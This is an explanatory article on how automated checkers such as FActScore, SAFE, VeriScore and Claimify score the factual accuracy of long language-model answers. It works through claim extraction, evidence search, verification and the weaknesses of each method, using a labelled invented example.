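# Checking the factual accuracy of long AI-written answers by splitting them into claims and searching for evidence

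## What it means to check a long answer claim by claim

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, often answer a question with several paragraphs that usually mix true statements with false ones. Factuality evaluation tries to measure how much of such an answer is true. People can do this by hand, but it is slow and expensive. For *FACTSCORE*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) hired freelancers to check short machine-written biographies against Wikipedia. Each biography cost about $4 to check because it contained, on average, between 26 and 41 separate facts, depending on the model.

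Researchers have therefore built automated checkers. A checker is the whole pipeline that turns an answer's text into a factuality score. The best known are FActScore, by Min and colleagues, and two 2024 successors, SAFE and VeriScore. All three split an answer into small claims, look for evidence on each one, and base the score on the share of claims that the evidence supports.

A short answer, such as "Oslo" for the capital of Norway, can be marked simply right or wrong. But a biography with 35 facts will nearly always contain some mistake, so a rule that requires every fact to be right would give almost every biography the same score as one that is entirely made up. Min and colleagues illustrate this with two biographies that both score zero under this rule, although the source supports two thirds of the facts in one and a tenth of the facts in the other.

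Checking sentence by sentence doesn't fix the problem, because one sentence can contain several facts. In the 2023 data, ChatGPT's sentences held 4.4 facts on average, and 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported information. One sentence in a biography of Ylona Garcia said she had appeared in three television programmes, but the annotators found support in Wikipedia for only one of the appearances. Such a sentence could be labelled "partly supported", but people disagree about where partial support begins. Claim-by-claim checking therefore uses a smaller unit, the atomic claim, which is a short statement that carries one piece of information. Many papers call it an "atomic fact", even though it may be false.

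### Four steps and a worked example

Checking an answer this way takes four steps:

1. Extract the claims from the text.
2. Find evidence on each claim in some evidence source, such as Wikipedia or the results of a web search.
3. Judge whether the evidence supports the claim.
4. Combine the verdicts into a score.

This scheme is still in use. *ElementCheck* (2026) describes SAFE, VeriScore and two later checkers as variations on it. In *EAVer* (2026), a single model carries out the whole procedure. It skips the evidence search for groups of claims in which it has high confidence, but it still splits the answer into claims and judges and reports on each one.

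Here is an invented example (the person, the medal and the film do not exist):

> Maria Lund, born in Oslo in 1951, won the Strand Medal in 1988 for her work on sea ice. She later advised on the film Cold Water.

Suppose the evidence source is an encyclopaedia article on Lund, also invented, that covers her birth and her medal but doesn't mention a film.

| Atomic claim | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Maria Lund was born in Oslo. | Supported |
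| Maria Lund was born in 1951. | Supported |
| Maria Lund won the Strand Medal in 1988. | Supported |
| Maria Lund won the Strand Medal for her work on sea ice. | Supported |
| Maria Lund advised on the film Cold Water. | Not supported |

Four of the five claims have support, so the score is 4/5 = 0.80. Judging the whole answer at once would have given a verdict of "false", and scoring it sentence by sentence would have given 0.50.

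This score is called factual precision. For an answer *y* with *n* atomic claims, of which the source supports *S*, the precision is *S*/*n*. To score a model, Min and colleagues average this figure over only the prompts it answered.

Precision doesn't measure what an answer leaves out. If the model had written only "Maria Lund was born in Oslo", it would have scored 1.00. Recall measures the share of what a good answer should contain that this answer does contain. Min and colleagues give the example of a biography of Mary I of England that has high precision but low recall, because it never explains how she got back into the line of succession and became queen. Recall is harder to compute because someone has to decide what belongs in the answer. Some checkers avoid this by using a fixed target number of supported claims.

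Precision and recall also describe how well a person or a program finds things. In *FEVER*, a large data set for automated fact-checking, Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2018) compared the evidence picked by ordinary annotators with the evidence found by experts, who had no suggested time limit and could search all of Wikipedia. The ordinary annotators reached 95% precision and 72% recall, which means that nearly all the evidence they picked was good, but they missed more than a quarter of what the experts found.

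### Supported is not the same as true

The claim about the film failed because the article contains nothing about it, though Lund may well have advised on Cold Water. A verdict of "not supported" means only that one particular source doesn't support the claim. Min and colleagues deliberately ask whether a source that the user trusts supports a claim, and reject measuring it against a single global truth.

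A source can fail to support a true claim, or it can support a false one. Min and colleagues took 30 claims that ChatGPT had made about little-known people and that Wikipedia did not support, and searched the rest of the web for them. They found support for three. One was about a memoir by Hibo Wardere, which Google Books lists but Wikipedia did not mention. Thirty claims are too few to give a firm rate, but they show that when the source has little information on a topic, some true claims will lower the score.

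It will also reward some false claims. Wikipedia's prose said that Sajid Nadiadwala won "various" debut-director awards for the film *Kick*, while a table on the site listed one. According to Min and colleagues, the table was right. A checker that retrieved only the prose would have marked a false claim as supported.

A claim can also fail in more than one way. Thorne and colleagues used three labels: supported, refuted, and not enough information. The line between the last two can be strict. For example, a sentence that calls Shakira a Colombian singer does not refute the claim "Shakira is Canadian", because people can hold two citizenships. Annotators were told to choose "not enough information" unless they found more explicit evidence.

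Many checkers merge the last two labels. FActScore does, and the instructions in *EAVer* also count a claim as unsupported when the evidence fails to confirm it. This loses information a reader would want. Of 30 unsupported claims that Min and colleagues examined from PerplexityAI, a chatbot with a search engine attached, 13 contradicted a specific sentence in Wikipedia. Another seven were judged unsupported because something was missing from Wikipedia, such as a film role that appears on neither the actress's page nor the film's. If Lund's article had given 1989 as the year of her medal and had confirmed the film, the answer would still score 0.80, even though it would now contain a clear error. *Beyond Precision* (2026) avoids this by counting contradicted claims separately.

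### What the score takes for granted

Min and colleagues state three assumptions behind their score, none of which is strictly true: that whether the source supports a claim is beyond debate, that all claims are equally important, and that the source contains no contradictions. Later work has largely kept these assumptions. *OpenFActScore* (Lage and Ostermann, 2025), an open-source version of the score, repeats all three, and the formal definition in *FactCorrector* (2026) still requires a passage that "undebatably supports" the claim.

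Two careful people can disagree about whether a source supports a claim. In the FActScore data, two annotators disagreed about whether Wikipedia supports the claim "Gerhard Fischer is an inventor". His article is titled "Gerhard Fischer (inventor)", and people widely credit him with the metal detector, but according to the article's text, Alexander Graham Bell invented such a device decades before Fischer's 1931 patent.

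Min and colleagues gave a tenth of their data to two annotators, who agreed on 96% of the labels for InstructGPT (an older OpenAI model), 90% for ChatGPT and 88% for PerplexityAI, or 91% overall. They attribute about 70% of the disagreements to real room for debate and most of the rest to annotator mistakes, which means roughly six claims in a hundred were debatable. They chose biographies because the facts in them are specific and objective, so the share is likely to be higher in an answer about something like the causes of a war.

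Percentages of agreement also flatter the raters a little, because two people who label at random will agree some of the time. Kappa is a statistic that corrects for this. *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, a guide for medical researchers, gives the general formula:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of cases on which the raters agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and a negative value means worse than chance. Suppose two people each mark 80 of 100 claims as supported, and they agree on 90. Their expected chance agreement is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, so kappa is 0.22/0.32, or about 0.69. If each had marked only 50 claims as supported and they still agreed on 90, kappa would be 0.80. Thorne and colleagues had five annotators label each of 7,506 claims and report a kappa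 of 0.68, using a version of the statistic for more than two raters. They call this encouraging given how hard the task was.

**All claims count equally.** Someone who asks what year Maria Lund won the Strand Medal cares about one of the five claims. Getting that year wrong lowers the answer's score by 0.20, the same as getting the film wrong. *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* (Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point with a question about the number of planets. A long answer that opens with "nine" but gets everything else right will score very well.

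To measure the effect, Wanner and colleagues had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, write a normal answer to each of 6,733 questions, then a version with the most important piece of information deleted and another with it falsified. On questions with a single right answer, falsifying that information lowered the average FActScore from 82.6 to 76.6, while deleting it made no real difference (82.8). When they counted only the claims that a model had labelled vital to the question, falsifying the information lowered the average much more, from 72.8 to 48.7.

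On open-ended requests, such as for a biography, the vital-only score fell by only seven points. That makes sense because a biography has no obvious key fact. Weighting claims equally is therefore a tolerable simplification for the task FActScore was designed around, but a poor one for pointed questions. *MAD-Fact* (2025) sets the weights another way, by having several strong models answer the same question and giving more weight to claims that more of them make.

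**The source can contradict itself.** In one example from the FActScore data, Wikipedia's text gives Tim Fischer's term as Australia's ambassador to the Holy See as 2009 to 2012, but a table gives 2008 as the start. *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models* (Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues, 2025) estimates how common such contradictions are. The team drew 700 facts at random from the English Wikipedia and used a language model with search to look for contradictions elsewhere in the encyclopaedia. The system flagged 44 facts, and people confirmed 23 of them, or 3.3% of the sample. The margin of error is wide (1.6% to 5.0%) because the sample is small. Semnani and colleagues treat the figure as a lower bound because the system will have missed some contradictions.

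A checker may stop searching too soon. François de Bourbon-Montpensier received the duchy of Châtellerault in 1515, but a Wikipedia table puts the creation of the title 23 years earlier. A checker that stops at one of these passages will return a confident verdict without finding the other. Semnani and colleagues estimate that 7.3% of the "supported" claims in FEVEROUS, another fact-checking data set built on Wikipedia, could have been labeled "refuted" if the annotator had found a different article. In a separate collection of contradictions that they assembled, more than half involved numbers. Many of these were off by one, often in a year, and biographies contain many years.

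In 2023, human annotators gave InstructGPT a score of 42.5, ChatGPT 58.3 and PerplexityAI 71.5, so errors of a few points did not matter much. Such errors would matter much more in comparing two models that both score above 95, because the difference between them could be smaller than the noise in the source.

### Where the method comes from

These checkers combine two older lines of research, one of which is the evaluation of summaries. In 2004 Nenkova and Passonneau proposed the Pyramid method. *QAPyramid* (2024) explains that experts first extract small content units from a reference summary, and annotators then mark which of those units a machine's summary contains. *Crowdsourcing Lightweight Pyramids for Manual Summary Evaluation* (2019) points out that the result is a kind of recall, because it measures how much of the reference material the machine's summary covers.

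FActScore kept the small unit but reversed the comparison, taking units from the machine's own text and checking whether an outside source supports them. This measures precision, and nobody has to write a reference answer. As in earlier methods, what counts as one unit is vague. A later definition describes units that need no further splitting, but *QAPyramid* calls this ambiguous. In the Lund example, one could list "Maria Lund won the Strand Medal" as a claim separate from its year and its reason, and the score would then be 5/6, or 0.83.

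The other line of research is fact verification, where the task is to find evidence for a given claim and judge the claim against it. Thorne and colleagues built a dataset of 185,445 claims for this task. Annotators wrote the claims from Wikipedia sentences, often changing the meaning, and then labelled each claim without seeing its source sentence. The best system in 2018 gave the right label with the right evidence 32% of the time. But each claim was already a single short statement, so systems did not have to extract claims from a longer text.

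Checking long answers from language models requires extracting their claims first. FActScore combined this extraction with checking against evidence, initially only for biographies. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) reports that FActScore's extraction method does not work for other subjects. SAFE searches the web for evidence on each claim, and VeriScore extracts only claims that evidence could confirm or refute, leaving out opinions and advice.

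## How FActScore, SAFE and VeriScore work, step by step

FActScore checks only biographies, so it can take its evidence from the person's Wikipedia article. SAFE and VeriScore accept answers on any subject, and most of their extra steps make up for not having a single known source.

### FActScore

The input is a short biography that a model wrote in response to the prompt "Tell me a bio of" followed by a name. Software splits the biography into sentences and gives them to InstructGPT one at a time, with some worked examples and the instruction "Please breakdown the following sentence into independent facts". Lage and Ostermann explain that the released code uses a keyword search to choose examples that resemble each sentence.

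One of the examples, about the astronaut Michael Collins, splits a single sentence into eight facts, five of which are longer and longer versions of one statement. The shortest is "Collins became an astronaut", and the longest adds that he was in the third group, that NASA selected the group, and that this happened in 1963. If only the year were wrong, one of the five facts would fail, but if Collins had never been an astronaut, all five would. Splitting this way gives extra weight to the core of a sentence, even though the formula counts all claims equally.

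When annotators revised InstructGPT's lists of claims for the labelled data, they split them further in 18% of cases and merged them in 34%. Min and colleagues still considered the lists close enough to human ones to use them unrevised in the automatic version.

InstructGPT processes one sentence at a time, so many claims keep their pronouns, as in "He is a producer". This does little harm because the checker searches only the article about the biography's subject. The checker uses a copy of English Wikipedia from 1 April 2023, split into passages of up to 256 tokens (words or parts of words). A search model uses the person's name and the claim to rank the article's passages.

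The verifier then receives the top five passages, the claim, and the question "True or False?". If the software has access to the probabilities the model gives to the two words, it picks the more likely one. These probabilities were not available for ChatGPT, so the software searches its reply for "True" or "False" instead. The score is the share of claims that get the answer "True".

For the second sentence about Maria Lund, InstructGPT would return something like "She advised on the film Cold Water", and the verifier should output "False".

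Min and colleagues compared four ways of reaching the verdict:

- **No context.** The verifier receives only the claim and the question, and has to rely on what it learned in training.
- **Retrieval.** The verifier also receives the five passages, as described above.
- **Masked-token likelihood.** Software hides one token of the claim at a time. Another model, which fills gaps by consulting a body of text, estimates how likely the hidden token is. The claim counts as supported if the average over all its tokens passes a threshold of 0.3.
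- **Ensemble.** A claim counts as supported only if it passes both the retrieval test and the masked-token test.

The masked-token test can catch errors that a verifier misses. A verifier built on a small version of LLaMA, Meta's open model, labeled the claim "Samuel Oboh is Nigerian" as supported even when it was given passages to check against. Min and colleagues attribute this to a strong association between names and nationalities. The masked-token test rejected the claim because of a passage that calls Oboh a Canadian architect.

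An ensemble of this kind can never give a higher score than either of its tests alone, which helps when the verifier is too lenient but hurts otherwise. On InstructGPT's biographies, the extra test raised the LLaMA verifier's F1 (a measure combining precision and recall) for spotting unsupported claims from 78.7 to 83.2, but lowered ChatGPT's from 87.5 to 86.6. The released code offers ChatGPT with retrieval alone and LLaMA with the ensemble.

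Min and colleagues also tried replacing "True or False?" with a question about the claim. A model turns the claim into a question with an expected answer, answers the question separately, and compares the two answers. For "Samuel Oboh is an architect", it produced the question "What is Samuel Oboh's job?" and answered "Vice President". Both this and the expected answer, "architect", were correct, but they didn't match, so the claim failed. The plain true-or-false question did better with every method they tried.

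The automatic version also lacks the "irrelevant" label, which human annotators could give a claim when, for instance, it only elaborated on something unsupported. They found no support for one of Ylona Garcia's television appearances, so they marked the claim that the programme "is a TV show" as irrelevant, whether or not it was true.

The published figures imply that irrelevant claims counted against the model. For ChatGPT, 50.0% of the labels were "supported", 27.5% "not supported" and 8.3% "irrelevant", and the rest were refusals to answer. Dividing 50.0 by the sum of these three percentages, 85.8, gives ChatGPT's published score of 58.3. A verifier that can only output "True" or "False" may well count an irrelevant claim in the model's favor.

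### SAFE

Relying on one article causes errors of its own. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty that correctly names the director of *The Devil's Advocate*. The film's Wikipedia page confirms the name, but Flaherty's page does not, so FActScore marks the claim as unsupported. For other answers, such as one about a chemical process, there may be no single right page to check.

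SAFE, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator by Wei and colleagues, replaces the Wikipedia article with Google. The later accounts by Zhao and colleagues and by Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024), in *VERISCORE*, give this procedure:

1. **Split.** A language model breaks each sentence into claims. The prompt is FActScore's, with a short description of the task in front.
2. **Revise.** A model rewrites each claim so that it makes sense on its own. "She advised on the film Cold Water" becomes "Maria Lund advised on the film Cold Water".
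3. **Filter.** A model decides whether the claim is relevant to the user's question. Irrelevant claims drop out.
4. **Search.** A model writes a Google query for the claim and collects the results, then does the same again, five times in all by default.
5. **Judge.** A model reasons over all the results together and decides whether they support the claim.

The revision step is necessary because Google, unlike a search within Lund's own article, has no way of telling who "she" is.

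For each claim, SAFE calls a model once to revise the claim, once to check its relevance, five times to write search queries and once to give a verdict, for a total of eight calls and five searches. It also makes one call per sentence to split the text into claims. ChatGPT's biographies in the FActScore data averaged about eight sentences and 35 claims, so SAFE would need about 288 model calls and 175 searches to check a typical one.

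Xie, Xing and colleagues (2024) object in *FIRE* that the number of searches is fixed in advance, however simple the claim is. In their own checker, the model decides after each search whether to give a verdict or write another query, and it can skip searching if it is confident. Extra searches may also find little new. Zhao and colleagues noticed many duplicate results when they ran SAFE, and Xie and colleagues found in their own system that models tend to repeat queries even when told to look for something new.

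Evidence from live web searches can also change between runs, whereas FActScore uses a frozen copy of Wikipedia. The effect may be small over short periods. *PASS-FC* (2025), which describes another checker that uses Google, reports that repeating an experiment two months later changed the checker's accuracy by no more than 0.5%.

#### The dispute over the relevance filter

Wei and colleagues justified the filter with an example in which a model, asked about the Eiffel Tower, adds that the Nile is in Egypt. Song and colleagues never saw a model do this in their experiments. They also ran SAFE's extraction on five texts and read what the filter removed. It removed about 23 of the 211 claims (11%), and 58% of those removed were relevant. The rest were either tautologies, such as "Castello Maniace is Castello Maniace", or not claims.

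In one case, a user asked what beautifully decorated castles looked like inside and whether any were especially beautiful. The answer named Castello Maniace in Sicily, and the filter discarded the claim that the castle was built from 1232 to 1239.

The effect on the score depends on which claims the filter discards. Suppose the evidence supports 190 of 211 claims, a precision of 90.0%. Wrongly discarding 13 supported claims would lower it only to 89.4%, but discarding 13 unsupported ones would raise it to 96.0%. A filter that tends to remove doubtful claims would therefore make a model look more accurate than it is.

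Zhao and colleagues also consider the filter unnecessary and leave it out of their own checker. But five texts are a small sample, and the FActScore data suggest that the problem depends on the kind of chatbot. Annotators found sentences irrelevant to the prompt in 24.7% of PerplexityAI's biographies, compared with 0.5% of InstructGPT's and 1.3% of ChatGPT's. PerplexityAI often copied search results whether or not they were relevant. For example, a biography of John Estes included claims about William Estes, an actor. Some relevance check still seems useful for answers from chatbots with web search, though perhaps not this filter.

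SAFE has a different weakness at the splitting step. The examples in its splitting prompt come from FActScore and are about people's lives and careers, yet Wei and colleagues applied it to prompts on 38 topics. The splitting prompt also doesn't say to leave out opinions or advice. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes a modified SAFE for checking answers by Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Before the usual steps, this version uses a prompt to extract verifiable facts and a filter to keep only statements that can be checked with a Google search.

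### VeriScore

VeriScore addresses this concern when it extracts claims. Song and colleagues wanted a checker for answers that mix facts with other material, such as an explanation that compares a plant pigment to a superhero's cape. Extracting that comparison as a claim would penalise the model for using a figure of speech.

VeriScore replaces SAFE's splitting, revision and filtering with a single prompt. The extraction model works through the answer one sentence at a time, with markers around the current sentence. It also sees up to three sentences before it, one sentence after it, and the user's question if there is one. If the text is not an answer to a question and the paragraph has more than five sentences, the model also sees the paragraph's opening sentence. The surrounding text is there only to help the model replace pronouns and phrases like "the victims" with names.

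The prompt instructs the model to leave out stories, personal experiences, hypotheticals, opinions, suggestions, advice and instructions, and to write "No verifiable claim" if nothing remains. One worked example is a sentence containing a quote from the basketball player Kevin Garnett, followed by speculation about how the sport's history might have gone differently. The only claim in the correct output is that Garnett said "you can't get your youth back".

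Song and colleagues define a verifiable claim as one that describes a single event or state, with whatever details of time, place and so on are needed to identify it. By this definition, "Jensen Huang founded NVIDIA in 1993 in California, U.S." is one claim, although FActScore's method would probably split it into several. The difference affects how much a mistake lowers the score. If the year were wrong in "Maria Lund won the Strand Medal in 1988 for her work on sea ice", FActScore would have one supported claim and one unsupported claim, while VeriScore would have a single unsupported claim if it kept the sentence whole.

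VeriScore's prompt doesn't apply this definition consistently. Another of its examples splits one sentence about sweet potatoes into five claims, including that the roots are large and that they are starchy. Still, VeriScore extracts fewer claims than FActScore overall. It extracted 2.1 claims per sentence from biographies by GPT-4, an OpenAI model, about half the 4.4 that FActScore's method extracted from biographies by ChatGPT. The biographies came from different models, but a gap this large suggests that the two checkers would divide by quite different claim totals when scoring the same answer.

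The number of claims also varies with the type of text, as it should. Answers to history questions yielded 1.9 claims per sentence, while fiction yielded 0.03, about one per story.

The checker then sends each claim to Google as it stands, without writing a separate query, and takes up to ten results. For each result it keeps the title, the link and the snippet, which is the short extract that the search engine shows. The verifier receives the claim and the whole list. For a claim *c* with parts *p*, and a list of results *E*, the rule for support is:

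c is supported if, for every p in c, some e in E supports p and no e in E contradicts p.

A claim is contradicted if some result contradicts one of its parts and none supports that part. It is inconclusive if the results neither support nor contradict some part, or if some results support a part that others contradict.

Song and colleagues began with these three verdicts, then merged the last two because contradictions were rare. Annotators judged 320 claims against their search results and found 176 supported, 9 contradicted and 135 inconclusive, so only about 6% of the unsupported claims contradicted the evidence. Contradictions were far more common among the unsupported PerplexityAI claims that Min and colleagues compared with Wikipedia. The two sets of claims came from different kinds of text, but the type of evidence probably matters too, since a two-line snippet contains less information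 that could contradict a claim than a full article does.

VeriScore needs far less work than SAFE. For a biography of eight sentences with about 17 claims, it makes eight model calls to extract the claims, runs 17 searches, and makes 17 more model calls to judge the claims.

Song and colleagues first used GPT-4 to extract claims and tested several commercial and open models as verifiers. To make the checker cheaper, they then trained two small open models to imitate the large ones: a version of Mistral 7B for extraction and a version of Llama 3 8B for verdicts. On 300 test sentences, Mistral's output matched GPT-4's exactly 43.7% of the time, and two of the researchers judged the remaining pairs to be close in quality, with GPT-4 slightly ahead. Some differences could still affect a verdict. GPT-4 wrote that "summarily" laying off workers can have devastating effects, and Mistral left out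 "summarily". Mistral also sometimes kept as one claim what GPT-4 split into two.

#### Testing the extraction on people

To compare VeriScore's claims with SAFE's, Song and colleagues took 15 texts from each of eight sources:

- Wikipedia articles
- ordinary web pages
- biographies by language models
- answers to history questions on Reddit
- simple explanations on Reddit
- conversations with ChatGPT
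- short stories
- personal anecdotes that people had posted for moral judgement

They extracted claims from each text with both methods, using GPT-4 for half the texts and Claude 3 for the other half. Three paid annotators then saw the two lists side by side in random order and chose the list that better covered the verifiable content and included less unverifiable material.

The three annotators chose SAFE in only 26 of 360 choices, and they marked 19 of those 26 as close calls. All three agreed on 99 of the 120 texts, with a kappa of 0.77. They chose VeriScore more often than SAFE in each of the eight sources, including biographies, the kind of text that SAFE's prompt was written for.

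The annotators had three main complaints about SAFE's lists of claims. Some claims were impossible to check, such as "My grandpa assembled a TV". Others were trivial or vague, such as "3.2 is a number". The lists were also repetitive. For example, a sentence about Longwood House, where Napoleon lived in exile, produced separate claims that it is a place, a Napoleonic museum, one of the best Napoleonic museums, and one of the best in the world.

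The comparison wasn't entirely fair to SAFE, because Song and colleagues left out its relevance filter to save time and money. That probably made little difference, since the filter correctly removed only about 10 of 211 claims in their test on five texts. A more serious limitation is that they asked annotators to reward exactly what VeriScore was designed to do. The result shows that VeriScore is much better at leaving out uncheckable material, but not that its final scores are more accurate.

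### Comparison and later versions

| | FActScore | SAFE | VeriScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Claim unit** | One piece of information, taken from a sentence on its own | The same, rewritten to make sense alone | One event or state with its details, taken from a sentence in context |
| **Evidence source** | Five passages from one Wikipedia article | Google results | Up to ten Google results, with title, snippet and link |
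| **Searches per claim** | One, within the article | Five by default | One |
| **Labels** | Supported, not supported | Supported, not supported, irrelevant | Supported, not supported |
| **Intended text** | Biographies | Factual answers on many topics | Long answers that mix facts with other material |

Zhao and colleagues combine parts of FActScore and SAFE in a checker called BAFE. It first compares each claim with a Wikipedia page. If the page doesn't support the claim, BAFE rewrites the claim and runs a single Google search. On 786 claims from biographies, BAFE agreed with the majority verdict of three annotators 89.3% of the time, SAFE 84.5% and FActScore 70.0%. The annotators could use the whole internet, so FActScore was bound to do badly on true claims that its one article left out. SAFE isn't limited to one article, but it still agreed with the annotators less often using five searches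 than BAFE did using a Wikipedia page and at most one search.

OpenFActScore keeps FActScore's procedure but replaces its models. Lage and Ostermann built it because FActScore depends on InstructGPT to split answers into claims, and the original LLaMA weights are no longer easy to obtain. Their version works with any model from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models.

They tested four open models in both roles. For splitting, they measured how close in meaning each model's claims were to human-corrected claims, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Google's Gemma scored 0.867 and the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo scored 0.864. Alibaba's Qwen scored 0.619 because it tended to write out its reasoning as well.

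OLMo was a poor verifier, however. It gave InstructGPT's biographies a score of 67.1, compared with 48.8 from Gemma and 42.5 from humans. Lage and Ostermann therefore use OLMo to split and Gemma to judge. The two models split almost equally well, and they chose OLMo because its training data are also public.

They then ran this combination on biographies by ten models that Min and colleagues had already scored with both of their original setups. Four of the ten show the pattern:

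| Model that wrote the biographies | FActScore with ChatGPT | FActScore with LLaMA and the masked-token test | OpenFActScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 73.1 | 59.9 | 50.1 |
| ChatGPT | 71.6 | 60.4 | 46.5 |
| InstructGPT | 52.8 | 41.7 | 35.9 |
| StableLM 7B | 17.3 | 16.3 | 9.2 |

The new scores correlate with both sets of old ones at over 0.99. The ten models rank in the same order as with the ChatGPT setup, and the only difference with the LLaMA setup is that ChatGPT ranks just ahead of GPT-4. But the scores themselves differ widely. GPT-4's biographies score 23 points lower in the last column than in the first, so scores from different setups can't be compared.

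Gemma's strictness as a verifier explains only a small part of this. On the human-corrected claims from ChatGPT's biographies, the score was 60.0 with Gemma as the verifier and 65.1 with ChatGPT, a gap of five points. With the full pipelines, on a different set of ChatGPT's biographies, the gap is 25 points. Most of the difference probably comes from the claims OLMo extracts, even though they looked very similar to the human ones.

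## Extracting claims that can be checked on their own

The verifier usually judges a claim without seeing the answer it came from. If extraction drops a name or a date, the verifier may judge a different statement from the one in the answer. If extraction skips a sentence, the score doesn't account for any mistakes in it.

Suppose the answer about Maria Lund had a third sentence: "Anyone curious about Lund's research should see this moving film, which came out in 1994." A careless extraction could produce claims like these:

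| Bad claim | Problem | Better |
|---|---|---|
| The film came out in 1994. | Nobody can tell which film | The film Cold Water came out in 1994. |
| Lund advised on Cold Water. | Many people are called Lund | Maria Lund advised on the film Cold Water. |
| Maria Lund, born in Oslo in 1951, advised on the film Cold Water. | A wrong birth year would make a claim about the film fail | Maria Lund advised on the film Cold Water. |
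| Maria Lund won the Strand Medal in Oslo. | The answer doesn't say where she won it | Maria Lund won the Strand Medal in 1988. |
| Maria Lund won a medal. | Repeats part of another claim | Leave out |
| Cold Water is a moving film. | Opinion | Leave out |

### Which sentences contain anything to check

People don't fully agree on which sentences contain a factual claim. Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, had three annotators label 6,490 sentences from answers by Microsoft Copilot, a chatbot that searches the web. Their agreement, measured with a statistic similar to kappa, rose from only 0.44 in the first practice round to 0.72 in the final round, after they had discussed their disagreements. About 63% of the sentences in the final sample contained a factual claim.

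Metropolitansky and Larson then ran several extraction methods on these answers with GPT-4o. SAFE, whose prompt has no rule for skipping sentences, returned claims for 99.5% of the sentences that contained one, but also for 93.5% of the sentences that didn't. VeriScore returned claims for only 2% of the sentences without one, but it skipped 32% of the sentences that did contain a claim. Annotators in the VeriScore study had strongly preferred its lists to SAFE's, so readers can prefer a list even when it omits many claims.

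Leaving out advice is also riskier in some fields than in others. *VETSCORE* (Kartáč, Tovarys and colleagues, 2026) checks answers to veterinary questions against the excerpts that the answers cite. It doesn't filter claims, because subjective ones are rare in this field and a filter might remove something important. For example, a filter that removes advice could drop a recommended drug dose for a dog, which is the part of the answer that most needs checking.

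### Resolving "she" and "the film"

Metropolitansky and Larson's method, Claimify, uses separate prompts for selection, ambiguity and splitting. It takes a question and its answer, and goes through the answer sentence by sentence, with some surrounding text as context.

In the first step, a model decides whether the sentence contains anything verifiable. If only part of the sentence is verifiable, the model rewrites it to keep only that part. The third sentence about Lund would become "This film came out in 1994." In the second step, the model looks for ambiguity and tries to resolve it from the question and the context. The example would then become "The film Cold Water came out in 1994." The last step splits the clarified sentence into claims.

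A claim can be ambiguous because of its grammar as well as its pronouns. "AI has advanced renewable energy and sustainable agriculture at Company A and Company B" could mean that both companies did both things, or that each did one. If the context describes Company A as building solar panels and Company B as reducing farms' water use, most readers would choose the second reading. But readers can't tell which reading is meant if both companies are described as "environmental pioneers".

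Claimify instructs its model to resolve an ambiguity only if readers would probably agree on the meaning. Otherwise, Claimify drops the whole sentence, including any parts that are clear. This avoids checking a claim that the answer may not have made. But a false sentence that is vague enough also goes unchecked, so it doesn't count against the answer.

Claimify can also put inferred context in square brackets. If someone asks about celebrities' views on the Middle East, "John has called for peace" may become "John [a celebrity] has called for peace [in the Middle East]". A reader can then see which words the extraction model added.

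In the sentence test, Claimify found claims in 93.9% of the sentences that contained one and correctly skipped 88.3% of the others. This was a better balance than SAFE or VeriScore achieved, though on a single dataset. Metropolitansky and Larson expect Claimify to have trouble with long bulleted lists. An item such as "Investing in renewable energy sources" may be a recommendation or a report of what a company did, and the sentence that shows which may be too far back to be included in the text given to the model.

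### Testing the extracted claims

A good set of claims should be faithful to the text, complete, and free of duplicates, and a reader should be able to understand each claim on its own.

A claim is faithful if it must be true whenever the source text is true. To test this, Metropolitansky and Larson gave GPT-4o each claim with its source sentence, the context and the question. GPT-4o disagreed with the researchers' own verdicts on five of 80 claims. A smaller model trained to judge whether one text follows from another disagreed with the researchers on 32 claims in one setup and 12 in another.

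Counting the sentences that yield a claim is too crude a measure of completeness. From "The iconic American flag has 50 stars and 13 stripes", one method might extract "The American flag is iconic" and another the number of stars and stripes. Both have found a claim, but only the second has captured the verifiable information. Metropolitansky and Larson therefore had a model list the pieces of information in each sentence, mark which are verifiable, and check which pieces the extracted claims cover.

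| Method | Verifiable details covered | Unverifiable details left out | Claims faithful to the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claimify | 87.6% | 88.8% | 99.0% |
| VeriScore | 56.1% | 96.9% | 99.2% |
| SAFE | 87.4% | 26.2% | 96.6% |

VeriScore's claims are almost always faithful, and it would rank first of the three on faithfulness alone, but its claims cover little more than half of what a checker could verify.

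Researchers usually ask people whether a claim has enough context to be understood alone, but Metropolitansky and Larson consider such judgments too subjective. For example, "John Smith supports government regulations" looks complete, but it came from a sentence about his remarks on a podcast about electric vehicles. A search might find that he opposes regulation in healthcare, and the claim would be judged false even though the original sentence was accurate. In contrast, a claim that "the court" halted the Florida recount looks incomplete but can only refer to one court.

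One way to test whether a claim can be checked on its own is to see whether adding the missing context changes the verdict. A model rewrites the claim with as much context as possible, and the checker searches for evidence on each version and judges it separately. Using Google search, the two versions got different verdicts for 11.5% of the claims extracted by Claimify, 11.9% of those extracted by VeriScore and 12.5% of those extracted by SAFE. Some of these differences may be noise, because the separate searches can return different evidence.

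In another 7% to 10% of cases, both versions had support, but the short version's evidence did not support the long one. For example, the text called Miller the architect of an immigration policy, but an article about a building architect could support the short version, "Miller has been described as an architect". Counting both kinds of failure, 80.6% of Claimify's claims passed, compared with about 78% for the other two, which is a small gain for a method designed to resolve ambiguity.

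The list of claims should have no duplicates, because repeated claims give one fact extra weight in the score. *CREDENCE* (Tran, Mai and Le, 2026) turns each claim into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and treats two claims as duplicates if their similarity is at least 0.92, where 1 means identical.

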